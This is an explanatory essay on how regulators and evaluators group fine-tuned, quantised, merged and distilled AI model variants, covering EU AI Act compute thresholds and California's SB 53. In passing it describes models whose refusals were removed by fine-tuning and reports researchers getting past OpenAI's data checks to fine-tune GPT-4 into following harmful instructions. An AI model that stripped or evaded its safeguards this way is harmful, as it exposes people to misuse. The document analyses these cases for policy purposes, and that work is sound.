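# How to group fine-tuned AI models for safety evaluation and regulation

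## Base models, fine-tuned variants and what regulators count

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model on additional data, usually far less than the original was trained on. The starting model is called the base model. A variant is any model made by changing the base model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A single base model can have thousands of variants, many made by people with no connection to the original developer. Safety evaluators cannot run every test on every variant, and it would be disproportionate to impose the full duties of a large AI company on someone who adjusts a model at home. Evaluators and regulators therefore need a rule for when two models count as the same.

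*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. One of the smaller families consists of Granite 3.1, a language model by IBM, and its 146 known descendants over five generations. Eighteen of these come directly from IBM's model. Five are fine-tunes and thirteen are quantised copies, which store the same weights at lower precision. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have descendants. Elsewhere on the site, the chain of descent runs to nearly 40 generations.

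### How a variant comes about

A language model starts as a network with random weights. In the large pre-training run, its developer feeds it trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the weights to make it better at predicting the next token. Most of its general knowledge comes from this stage. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act, a model's lifecycle begins with this run.

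A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. The developer next trains it on examples of instructions with good responses, and often uses human judgements of its answers as a reward signal (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Training to refuse harmful requests is part of the same stage. Some developers publish both the version from before this stage and the version from after it. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) describes experiments on two such pairs, from the open model families Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. Engineers often use "base model" only for the earlier version, but when tracing which model a variant was made from, either can be the base, because people make variants from both.

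Full fine-tuning continues training and can change every weight. It needs enough hardware to hold and update the whole model, which most private users don't have for the largest models.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs far fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights frozen. It trains two thin matrices, B and A, alongside a weight matrix W, and the model then computes with W + sBA, where s is a scaling factor. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a typical rank of 16, meaning that B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as W.

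Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from sixteen bits to four shrinks a model with 400 billion weights from 800 gigabytes to about 200. This requires no training, though the rounding changes the weights slightly. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) expected quantisation to degrade performance in most cases.

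Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs or internal representations of a more capable "teacher". The student can take on much of the teacher's behaviour without copying any of its weights.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models. The simplest methods need no further training. A developer can average the weights, or take the early layers from one model and the later layers from another, as in the experiments on Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. According to *Model Merging by Output-Space Projection* (2026), one motive is to combine the skills of fine-tuned models that other people have published, often as LoRA adapters.

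Developers can combine these methods, which is a large part of why there are so many variants. *Pramana* (2026), a project that fine-tuned models on a classical Indian school of logic, released the result as a small adapter, as a complete model with the adapter added in, and as quantised copies of that model. Two quantised fine-tunes can also have different weights because the steps were done in a different order. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) explains that QLoRA keeps an unrounded adapter beside a 4-bit base, whereas "merge-aware" training adds the adapter to the base first and then rounds the sum.

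Other changes alter what a user sees without changing the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues include better prompts, access to tools and different ways of sampling answers in this group, because none of them changes the weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the Hugging Face ecosystem, also uses weights to decide whether one model derives from another. Its annotators recorded a model as derived if its maker had trained, quantised or merged another model's weights, but not if the two only shared an architecture or code. By that test, a distilled student derives from whatever model supplied its starting weights, not from its teacher.

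A variant's ancestry can be hard to establish. The family trees that Laufer and colleagues drew depend on tags on each model's page, so they miss any relationship that nobody logged. Documentation also gets shorter from one generation to the next, with a parent's description on average about twice as long as its child's. The weights offer a partial check. *Witness Overlap* (2026) presents a method that compares models within a family to work out which descends from which. Given every available comparison model, the method found all three roots and the right direction for all 37 parent–child links in three families, even after every model had been quantised. It also usually placed a merge of two relatives below their common root, but it could not identify the two models that had been merged.

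### A running example

An imaginary family of models illustrates the difficult cases. Base A is a large language model whose developer trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, then released it for download. A hospital group fine-tunes it on medical text, and a software company fine-tunes it on code. A hobbyist publishes a quantised copy for cheaper hardware. Somebody else merges it with Base B, another company's model, by stacking layers from the two. The merged model behaves mostly like Base A, but it answers some harmful requests that Base A refuses. Its maker may have intended this or may not have noticed.

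Most of the models in this family have real counterparts. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) lists twelve public fine-tunes for each of two Llama models. The smaller Llama's fine-tunes include versions for coding, mathematics, multilingual use and safety. Both lists also include an "abliterated" version, the community's term for a model whose tendency to refuse requests has been removed.

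### Capability, tendency and safeguard

Modifying a model can change its capabilities, behavioural tendencies or safeguards, and it can change one without the others. A capability is something a competent user can get the model to do, such as finding a flaw in a program. A behavioural tendency, or propensity, is what the model usually does when it has several options, such as admitting uncertainty or flattering the user. A safeguard is a barrier to misusing a capability. Some safeguards, such as a filter on a company's website, are separate from the model and are not included when someone downloads the weights. Refusal is trained into the weights. Strictly speaking, it is a tendency, but it deserves separate treatment because its purpose is to keep a capability out of reach, and because people can remove it without removing the capability.

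The clearest example is the variant with weakened refusals, which may score the same as Base A on a test of chemical knowledge but is more dangerous with careless or malicious users. The medical variant could be better at diagnosis, more confident in tone, and just as likely to refuse, or less likely, since fine-tuning on harmless data can also disturb refusals. The quantised copy might lose some skill at hard problems but keep the same tone and refusal behaviour.

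Pacchiardi and colleagues made the same point, that a system's propensities, and with them its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same. Their preferred measure nonetheless compares only capabilities, and they left propensities to future work. They also noted that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. An evaluator who wants to know whether a variant is "the same" as its base has to specify in which of these respects, because a single score will not cover all of them.

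### Training compute and the EU thresholds

EU regulators needed something easier to measure than behaviour, and they chose training compute: the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. For large language models of the "dense" kind, which use all their parameters for every token, the European Commission gives this approximation:

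C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters (in practice, the weights) and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more.

Under this formula, a smaller model can require more compute than a larger one if it is trained on more data. One of the Commission's worked examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which takes 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. A provider can also estimate compute from hardware use by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. With either method,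 the estimate should be accurate to within 30%.

Under the European Commission's indicative criterion, an AI model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must produce documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Because the criterion is only indicative, a speech-transcription system trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can do little else, and a model below the threshold can qualify if it has broad abilities. The research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold when the guidelines appeared in July 2025, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

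The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", matching those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider must then also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, but not by pointing to safeguards such as refusals or filters, because the European Commission treats those as ways of managing the risk and not as reasons to deny it.

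Neither figure had changed by the summer of 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary from July, still gave 10^23, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which shows the consolidated law after that month's amendments, still gave 10^25. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the higher threshold within months. It also reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one.

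Suppose that Base A has 400 billion parameters and that its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above both lines. If the makers of the fine-tuned variants update all the weights, the family might look like this:

| Variant | What its maker did | Compute spent on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Trained on 100 million tokens | 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP |
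| Coding | Trained on 15 billion tokens | 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Quantised copy | Rounded the weights | No training |
| Merge with Base B | Stacked layers from both | No training |
| Weakened refusals | Trained on 1 million tokens | 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP |

Even the coding variant adds only a thousandth of the compute used to train Base A. The merge's total depends heavily on the counting method. Its maker trained nothing, but the European Commission counts the compute behind all the merged weights toward the 10^25 threshold. For distillation, the Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher from the student's total, but includes the compute used to generate private training data with the teacher.

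### What a grouping decides

Pacchiardi and colleagues held that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one, and they compared the problem to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one. If they are right, a grouping can only be better or worse for a particular purpose. Three purposes are common, and people often confuse them.

How regulators group models can determine which ones a rule covers. If they count the medical variant as the same model as Base A, the systemic-risk rules that apply to Base A also apply to the variant, and regulators don't have to decide separately whether a hospital assistant is one of the world's most advanced models.

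A legal definition can also determine which test results count for which models. Base A's developer may have spent months testing whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. The definition cannot establish whether those results hold for the coding variant or the quantised copy, because that depends on how those models behave.

To determine who must keep a model's documentation, assess its risks and report its accidents, the European Commission looks at who made the change. Further development by the original provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle. Anyone else who modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change is significant, and the indicative threshold is a third of the original training compute. A quantised copy of Base A is therefore part of Base A's lifecycle if Base A's developer makes it, but an outsider's modification if the hobbyist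 does, even when the two files are identical. Fine-tuning through a developer's online service is harder to classify, because the customer chooses the data while the developer keeps the weights. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor.

There are four main ways to group variants. The broadest treats all variants of a base as one model because they all come from the same pre-training run. A finer one classifies each variant by what its maker did to it, so a quantised copy and a medical fine-tune fall into different classes. Regulators can instead set a threshold for training compute and count a variant as a new model only if the modification exceeds it. Or evaluators can compare each version with one that has already been fully assessed, and test it less if the two are similar enough.

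## The case for treating all variants of a base as one model

The broadest grouping treats Base A and everything made from its weights as one model, regardless of what each variant's maker changed. The EU has adopted a narrower form of this rule that covers only variants a provider makes from its own model. The case for a single category depends on where a model's capabilities come from, how easily a developer could otherwise stay below a threshold, and who can best afford to test.

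### Shared capabilities

A language model gets most of its capabilities from pre-training. The hospital group fine-tuned Base A on 100 million tokens, but Base A had already been pre-trained on 150,000 times as many. If Base A can help someone make a biological weapon, the medical variant and the quantised copy probably can too. Refusals give limited protection, because anyone who has the weights can remove them with further training. On this view, pre-training largely determines the worst that any variant can do, so evaluators learn more from studying the base thoroughly than from testing a thousand variants briefly.

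EU law fits this reasoning, since the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. If an outsider modifies a systemic-risk model enough to become the provider of a new model, the European Commission presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities.

The strength of this argument depends on how much of a model's ability comes from pre-training, and that share may be falling. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a legal analysis from December 2025, Hacker and Holweg warned that progress in distillation and reinforcement learning could soon make high compute thresholds obsolete. Tests of the base can miss a capability added by reinforcement learning after pre-training, because that capability may be weak or missing in the base. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a draft from April 2025, described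 the focus on the large pre-training run as especially likely to change as the technology developed.

### Splitting a training run

Suppose a developer plans to use 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model, which would put the model over the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. The developer uses 8 × 10^24 on pre-training and names the result, then uses the remaining 6 × 10^24 on further training and calls the result a second model. If the compute count restarted at zero for the second model, neither model would cross the threshold.

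Treating the two as one model prevents this, because all compute from the start of pre-training counts toward the threshold. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold must monitor its compute throughout the model's lifecycle. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Hiring a contractor for the second stage doesn't avoid the threshold either, since work done on the provider's behalf counts as the provider's own.

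A rule for counting compute could achieve much of this without treating all variants as one model. The Commission already counts the compute used to produce any existing weights that a model starts from, so the second model would total 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP even if it were legally a new model. Treating the two as one model would also keep the first model's incident reports and known weaknesses on record for the second, so the developer could not start a new record without them.

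Splitting the work between independent companies is harder to stop. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. According to Hacker and Holweg, the April draft would have made the second company the provider of a systemic-risk model, because its training pushed the combined total past 10^25. They approved of that clause as a guard against fragmented development.

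The final guidelines do not include it. Their indicative test for outsiders compares the modification with the original training, and 2 × 10^24 is less than a third of 9 × 10^24. The first company therefore stays below the threshold, and the second may not count as a provider. The European Commission could still argue that the second company had significantly changed the model's systemic risk, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

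### Who can best afford to test

Base A's developer knows how it trained the model, has the earlier test results and owns or rents the hardware to run more tests. In law and economics, the principle for such cases is to place the duty on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Hacker and Holweg used this principle to argue against exempting models that only write code. They reasoned that it costs less for one company to act at the source than for a thousand to act downstream, and that the downstream companies often cannot see the model's design or training data. The same reasoning favours one category per base, with the original developer answerable for it.

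Hacker and Holweg did not go that far. The original developer often doesn't know that someone has fine-tuned its model, and they argued that it must not be required to know. They imagined an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If only original providers had duties, nobody would have to evaluate the resulting chatbot, because the organisation would not be a provider and the original provider would not have done the fine-tuning.

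They propose instead that the developer run standard tests on the base, and that whoever adapts it test the result in the setting where people will use it. If someone keeps a copy of the base, an evaluator can also give both models the same prompts to see whether a fault came from the base or the adaptation. For Base A, the developer would do most of the testing for weapons knowledge, and the hospital group would check the advice on drug doses. This seems the better reading of the least-cost argument, because who can test most cheaply depends on the risk.

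### The EU lifecycle rule

Paragraphs 22 to 24 of the Commission's July 2025 guidelines contain the EU's version of the single category. They begin with two recitals, the explanatory passages at the front of the AI Act, which say that providers of systemic-risk models should assess and reduce risks throughout the model's lifecycle and protect the model against theft for as long as appropriate during that lifecycle. The provider's duties therefore depend on when the lifecycle starts and what it includes.

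The European Commission acknowledges that it is difficult to define what counts as a single model, because developers work iteratively and distil, quantise and merge models along the way. It therefore interprets "model" broadly. Changes that the provider makes after the large pre-training run, or has others make on its behalf, don't create a new model, whether they come before or after release. Smaller experimental runs before the large one don't start the model's lifecycle.

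The provider's duties then apply as follows. The last three rows concern only systemic-risk models.

| Duty | What the single category means for it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The provider draws it up for each model and keeps it up to date throughout the lifecycle |
| Copyright policy | It applies throughout the lifecycle, and one policy can serve all the provider's models |
| Public summary of training content | The provider publishes one for each model, and a separate template specifies when to update it |
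| Risk assessment and mitigation | Both continue throughout the lifecycle, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions |
| Governance measures | They apply throughout the lifecycle, and the provider can develop some of them once for all its models |
| Cybersecurity | It covers the model and its physical infrastructure, where appropriate for the entire lifecycle |

If Base A's developer releases its own coding version, it needs to update its existing documents but doesn't need to start a new set. The release could well count as a "key decision" that calls for a fuller risk assessment, though the guidelines don't list which decisions are key. Under the guidelines, measures should be effective, adequate and proportionate to the risk, so the provider initially judges how closely to examine each version.

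Treating all variants of a base as one model extends exemptions as well as duties. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this extension to those models throughout their lifecycle. A version released in 2026 can therefore have the later deadline if it comes from the same pre-training run as a model that its provider released in early 2025. A rival's model from a new run gets no extension, even if the two are equally capable. A single category meant to stop evasion can also reward a provider for building on an old base.

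### When the provider's change and an outsider's differ

The April draft treated providers differently. A provider's own modification could create a "distinct model" if it used enough compute, while smaller changes produced only "model versions". The cut-off was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for the general duties, such as documentation, and about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the systemic-risk duties. Above the higher cut-off, the European Commission would have presumed a significant change in systemic risk.

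Under the earlier text, if Base A's developer had made the coding variant itself, using 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, the variant would have counted as a distinct model for documentation but only as a version of Base A for systemic risk. The final text removed this split. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two documents, describes the provider's later development as "never a new model" and notes that the compute threshold applies only to downstream actors.

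The resulting asymmetry can be much larger than it was for the quantised copy. Training Base A on another 10 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, two-thirds of the compute used in the original training. An outsider who does this becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model and must notify the Commission, but if Base A's developer does it as later development of the same model, no new model exists.

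Distinguishing variants by who made them makes little sense as a description of the models. Pacchiardi and colleagues compared a model that a company alters in-house before release with one that changes by learning from its users, and argued that a test of behavioural change should not depend on which of these happened. By the same logic, it should not depend on who made the change.

The asymmetry is easier to defend as a way to assign responsibility. Base A's developer already has duties, so calling its next version a new model would mostly change the paperwork. An outsider starts with none of a provider's duties, so some event must trigger them in law. An original provider can also know what its own engineers are doing, but the European Commission argues that it cannot reasonably foresee how a very large outside modification will change the systemic risk.

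That reason implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller outside modifications and should allow for them when it assesses the base. This matters because few outsiders will become providers themselves; the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the change of status as exceptional and expects the vast majority of developers to avoid it. The medical variant falls outside Base A's lifecycle because an outsider made it, and its maker doesn't acquire a provider's duties either. A single category in the full sense would include the variant, much as California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have extended the original developer's duties to many "derivatives".

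Fine-tuning through an API, the interface customers use to access a model on the developer's servers, shows how much depends on who modified the model. Suppose the hospital group uploads its medical text and receives access to a tuned model. The European Commission, in footnote 12 of its guidelines, calls for a case-by-case assessment of who made the change and suggests control of the weights as a factor.

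If control determines whether a model is part of Base A's lifecycle, the tuned model is included, and the developer has to cover it in its documentation and risk assessment. A developer with thousands of such customers would have to monitor thousands of variants. If the hospital group had downloaded the weights and trained on the same text, the tuned model would fall outside the lifecycle.

A good practical argument for the control test is that a developer that runs the training can screen the customer's data, test the tuned model before it goes live and withdraw it later. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy. But the customer knows what the model is for, and training for the hospital's purposes is hard to describe as work on the developer's behalf. The footnote leaves the question open.

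### Mixed and hidden ancestry

Grouping by base assumes that every variant has one base. A merge of Base A and Base B has two, so it has two pre-training runs and apparently two lifecycles. If one company developed both bases and merged them, the merge would be later development of each, and therefore the same model as each. Base A and Base B would then be the same model as each other, although the company trained them separately. To avoid this, a regulator could assign the merge to the parent that supplied more of the weights, treat it as a new model, or accept that it can be the same model as each base without the bases being the same model as each other. The guidelines list merging among the reasons lifecycles are hard to delineate but give no rule for choosing a parent.

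The European Commission's guidelines add up the compute behind all the weights in a merged model, which produces an odd result. Suppose two models were trained with 6 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP, each below the threshold for presumed systemic risk. If somebody averages their weights on a home computer, the merged model counts as 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP and is presumed to pose systemic risk, even if it performs worse than either parent. Its maker may still not be a provider, since averaging takes almost no computation and the guidelines don't explain whether the second parent's compute counts as part of the "modification".

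Distillation causes the opposite problem, because it can transfer a capability from one family to another without transferring the weights. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released several models it had made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on text generated with its own reasoning model, R1. The resulting models belong to the Qwen and Llama families by weights, but much of their skill at step-by-step reasoning came from R1. An evaluator who grouped them by base would overlook R1's contribution to their abilities.

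The compute rules won't catch this either, because the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count toward the student's total. Hacker and Holweg would close the gap by presuming that a model distilled from one above a threshold has the required capabilities unless there is evidence to the contrary. This is a sensible fix, and it follows the original argument about shared capabilities more faithfully than grouping models by shared weights does. However, it gives up the simplicity of the family tree, since a student can then inherit from a model whose weights it doesn't share.

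The guidelines don't settle how to classify a model that the provider itself distills. They mention distillation among the techniques through which a provider may develop "a model", so a small student that Base A's developer trains from scratch on Base A's outputs could arguably belong to Base A's lifecycle. It could equally be the product of a new pre-training run.

They also don't specify how large a training run must be to start a new lifecycle. The 10 trillion extra tokens in the earlier example might count as later development of Base A or as a second pre-training run, depending on how the developer describes them. A developer that always continues training from an old checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) could claim to have had only one model for years.

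Outsiders often cannot check whether two models share a pre-training run. DeepSeek disclosed that R1 and its general-purpose model V3 came from the same run, so anyone can tell that they count as one model in the EU's sense. But a company that offers its models only through its own service can release a series of them without revealing which share a run. Their names are a poor guide, because a new version number may mean a new pre-training run or just a few weeks of extra fine-tuning. Some methods can infer descent from a model's weights, but outsiders don't have access to the weights of these models.

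The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request a model's technical documentation, which the Commission says includes the training process and the computing resources. The office can therefore apply the lifecycle rule to closed models when an independent evaluator can't. The evaluator has no sound basis for treating two releases as one family until the developer discloses that they came from the same training run.

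### Unlike models under one label

Even when the ancestry is clear, models with the same label can differ in the ways that matter most, as Base A and the merge with weakened refusals do. A hospital that reads "Base A, assessed for systemic risk" learns little about the version it is about to install. Hacker and Holweg note that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly, so they reject any test based only on dataset size or the number of changed parameters.

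Fine-tuning can also change capabilities, which weakens the case for one category more because that case starts from shared capabilities. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law firm's commentary, reports that institutions have fine-tuned open-weight models and rapidly seen a material effect on capabilities, using modest datasets and far less than a third of the original compute. It includes no measurements or model names, so we can't tell from it how common this is or whether the new capabilities were dangerous. For example, a model can become much better at processing insurance claims without becoming any better at designing a virus.

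Defenders of the single category reply that it identifies who must keep assessing the risks, without implying that all variants behave alike. Under the lifecycle rule, the duty to assess systemic risk is continuous, so Base A's developer cannot answer a question about its latest version by pointing to an assessment of the first. Treating every update as a new model might produce more assessments on paper, but it would also invite disputes about whether each update was large enough to need one. How much testing a given version requires is a separate matter, which the EU handles in its Code of Practice, using a separate definition of "model".

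The reply depends on enforcement, and until recently there was none. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their risk duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, December 2026), written by a lawyer who represents such providers. A company that let its assessment lapse after the first version now runs a real legal risk.

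The duty to reassess still has gaps. Providers of models below the systemic-risk threshold must keep their documentation current, but these rules do not require them to repeat safety tests. The duty also covers only the versions that Base A's developer makes, not those that other people make from the download. Nobody has a continuing duty to test the hobbyist's quantised copy or the merge with weakened refusals, even though both share Base A's most dangerous knowledge, which is the main reason for putting them in its category.

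## The case for classifying each variant by its modification

The alternative to one category per base model is to classify each variant by what its maker changed, and to match the tests and duties to that change. A quantised copy might get a short check, a medical fine-tune might be tested on its clinical advice, and a variant with weakened refusals might get a full risk assessment. Variants of different base models could then share a category.

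### Why the modification matters

Patients at the hospital group get answers from the medical variant, so its errors are the ones that can hurt them. Hacker and Holweg imagine a chatbot that assesses people for car insurance and discriminates against some because its maker adapted it with biased company records. In another example, a model falsely accuses someone of a crime because the fine-tuning data contained many news reports of similar accusations. In both cases the base model could pass every test, because the fault came from data that the base model's developer never saw.

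A modification can also make a model more capable. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites 2023 work by Davidson and colleagues on ways to improve a finished model, including fine-tuning, access to tools and better prompting. Most of these raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The figures come from ordinary benchmarks, so they don't show that dangerous abilities grow as fast. Several of the techniques don't change the weights, so an unmodified copy of Base A could benefit from them too.

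Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards just as cheaply. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers got past OpenAI's checks on training data and used the company's own API to fine-tune GPT-4 until it acted on harmful instructions. The original developer can't easily predict such changes, and usually lacks the specialist knowledge to judge a variant built for hospitals or insurers.

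Regulators in other industries already classify modifications. In the US and the EU, a company that wants to alter a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate, which covers both the new part and its effect on the original design. Minor changes get lighter treatment, while a very extensive redesign may need a new certificate for the whole aircraft. EU and UK drug regulators only need to be notified of small changes to a licensed medicine, but require prior approval for changes that could affect safety. Williams and colleagues draw on both examples. Aviation engineers know which changes affect an aircraft's balance or strength, but evaluators have no equally reliable list for AI models, which weakens the analogy.

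In March 2025, Williams and colleagues called verifiable cases of a downstream modification causing concrete harm "surprisingly scarce". They suggested this might be because a causal link is hard to prove and news reports rarely mention whether anyone had modified the model. That is plausible, particularly for sexual deepfakes, but the argument still rests mainly on experiments.

### Ways to sort the variants

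A regulator who wants to classify modifications must decide which feature of them to use. Each choice divides Base A's family differently:

| Sorting principle | What it does to Base A's family |
|---|---|
| Method | Groups the medical, coding and weakened-refusals variants as fine-tunes, and separates the quantised copy and the merge |
| Training data | Separates all three fine-tunes, and leaves the quantised copy and the merge unclassified because their makers added no data |
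| Intended domain | Separates the medical and coding variants, and leaves everything else with Base A as general-purpose |
| Effect on safeguards | Groups the merge with the weakened-refusals variant, and leaves the others unclassified until someone tests them |
| Identity of the maker | Groups the hospital's and the software company's variants, and separates those by hobbyists and anonymous users |

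According to Williams and colleagues, a good criterion would track risk closely, be easy to measure, be hard to game, and not cover too many people. None of these five criteria meets all four conditions.

The method used to modify a model is easy to record, and Hugging Face already has separate tags for fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantised copies. But grouping by method puts the hospital's model in the same class as one that somebody trained to answer harmful requests. A fixed list of methods also goes out of date as people invent new ones.

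Training data is more informative. A rule could single out models fine-tuned on material about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but Williams and colleagues note that such material is hard to separate from general biology. The hospital's medical text, which has chapters on infectious disease and poisoning, would be hard to classify under such a rule.

Classifying variants by intended domain suits harms that depend on where people use a model. EU law already classifies complete AI systems this way. As Hacker and Holweg explain, a company that uses a general chatbot to screen job candidates becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it hasn't changed the model. But the domain only describes intended use. Anyone can describe the merge as a general assistant, and people can use the coding variant to write malware.

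Grouping variants by the modification's effect on safeguards is the principle most closely tied to misuse, but an evaluator usually has to test the variant to find out what the effect was. Grouping by identity is easier, because a company's revenue or headcount is simple to check. These figures also indicate who can afford the testing, but Williams and colleagues rate size as a poor proxy for risk.

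The whole approach has a serious difficulty. The principles that a regulator can easily apply from a form are only loosely related to risk. Those more closely related to risk require someone to test each variant, which is the work that classification was supposed to reduce.

Hacker and Holweg try to avoid this problem by combining principles. Under their "compute and consequence scanning" test, a modification is substantial if it uses a large share of the original training compute or if a structured review of its likely consequences reveals a major risk. A small fine-tune on ordinary industrial data would usually be insubstantial, while an equally small one on hate speech would be substantial. They treat both reinforcement learning from feedback and any change to the weights that disables refusals as generally substantial. They also consider a distilled model to be a new model.

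By this test, the weakened-refusals variant is a substantial modification, even though its maker trained it on only a million tokens. The coding variant probably isn't, and the medical variant's classification depends on the review. The lists of techniques include neither quantisation nor merging, so the merged variant's classification also depends on the review, and its maker may not have noticed that it answers harmful requests.

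The rule for weighing different risks is also unclear. Hacker and Holweg count a change as substantial if it greatly increases any relevant risk, but as insubstantial if it worsens only one kind of risk and improves those that matter most for the intended purpose. If the medical variant gives much safer clinical advice than Base A but is also more likely to explain how to culture a pathogen, the two parts of the rule seem to conflict. For a risk this severe, the first part should prevail.

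### California's rule for modified versions

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the law firm ZwillGen, requires new disclosure for some modifications. It applies to "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Base A took only 3.6 × 10^25, but the rest of this example assumes that its developer trained it on three times as much data, which would put it over the threshold.

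The enacted text of California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report must include the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way for the public to contact the developer. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A model card, the document that normally accompanies a release, can serve as the report.

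The law's list of definitions does not include "substantially modified". Large developers must instead explain in a published safety framework how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a report. Two companies could therefore make the same change to similar models, and only one would have to report it. The law provides some protection against abuse. A large developer must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days and must not make materially false statements about complying with it. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must publish the shorter report but don't have to write down a criterion.

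The duty also applies only if the company deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party for purposes other than mainly developing or evaluating it. A company that heavily modifies a model but uses it only in-house doesn't have to publish a report. If it is a large developer, it must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

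Earlier drafts would have let California's Attorney General make rules on some of the law's key definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The final version instead has the Department of Technology recommend updates to the Legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027. The definitions the department must consider include "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "substantially modified version".

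Before the bill became law, critics disagreed with its drafters over models modified by third parties. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter article, argued that the original developer could be fined for not reporting on a version that an unaffiliated company had altered. The developer might not know about the change or be able to get the necessary information, and with open weights it might not even know who had made the change. The article proposed adding a sentence saying that such modifications create no new duties for the original developer.

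The reporting provision in the enacted law has no such sentence, but its wording still favours the developer. It requires a report before or at the time of deployment, and a company can't meet that deadline for a release it doesn't know about. The more natural reading is that whoever deploys the modified version must report, if it is itself a frontier developer.

The hospital group probably isn't a frontier developer, because the definition refers to the computing power that "the person has used", and the hospital used very little. *More on SB 53* reached the same conclusion and predicted that large companies would commonly license someone else's model and customise it, which would keep them outside the law. A reader disputed this in a comment, because the law counts the original training run toward a modified model's total. But that provision determines whether the model is a frontier model,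 and a separate provision determines who counts as its developer.

If this reading is right, nobody has to publish a report on the hospital's variant or on the merge. SB 53 classifies a developer's own releases by how much they have changed, but it excludes most people who make variants.

### The number of variants

The main objection to classifying each variant is that there are too many. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) counted 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters on Hugging Face for four base models with one to two billion parameters each. Of these, 1,253 came from Llama 3.2 1B. A larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, had 3,353 on its own. These figures exclude merges and quantised copies.

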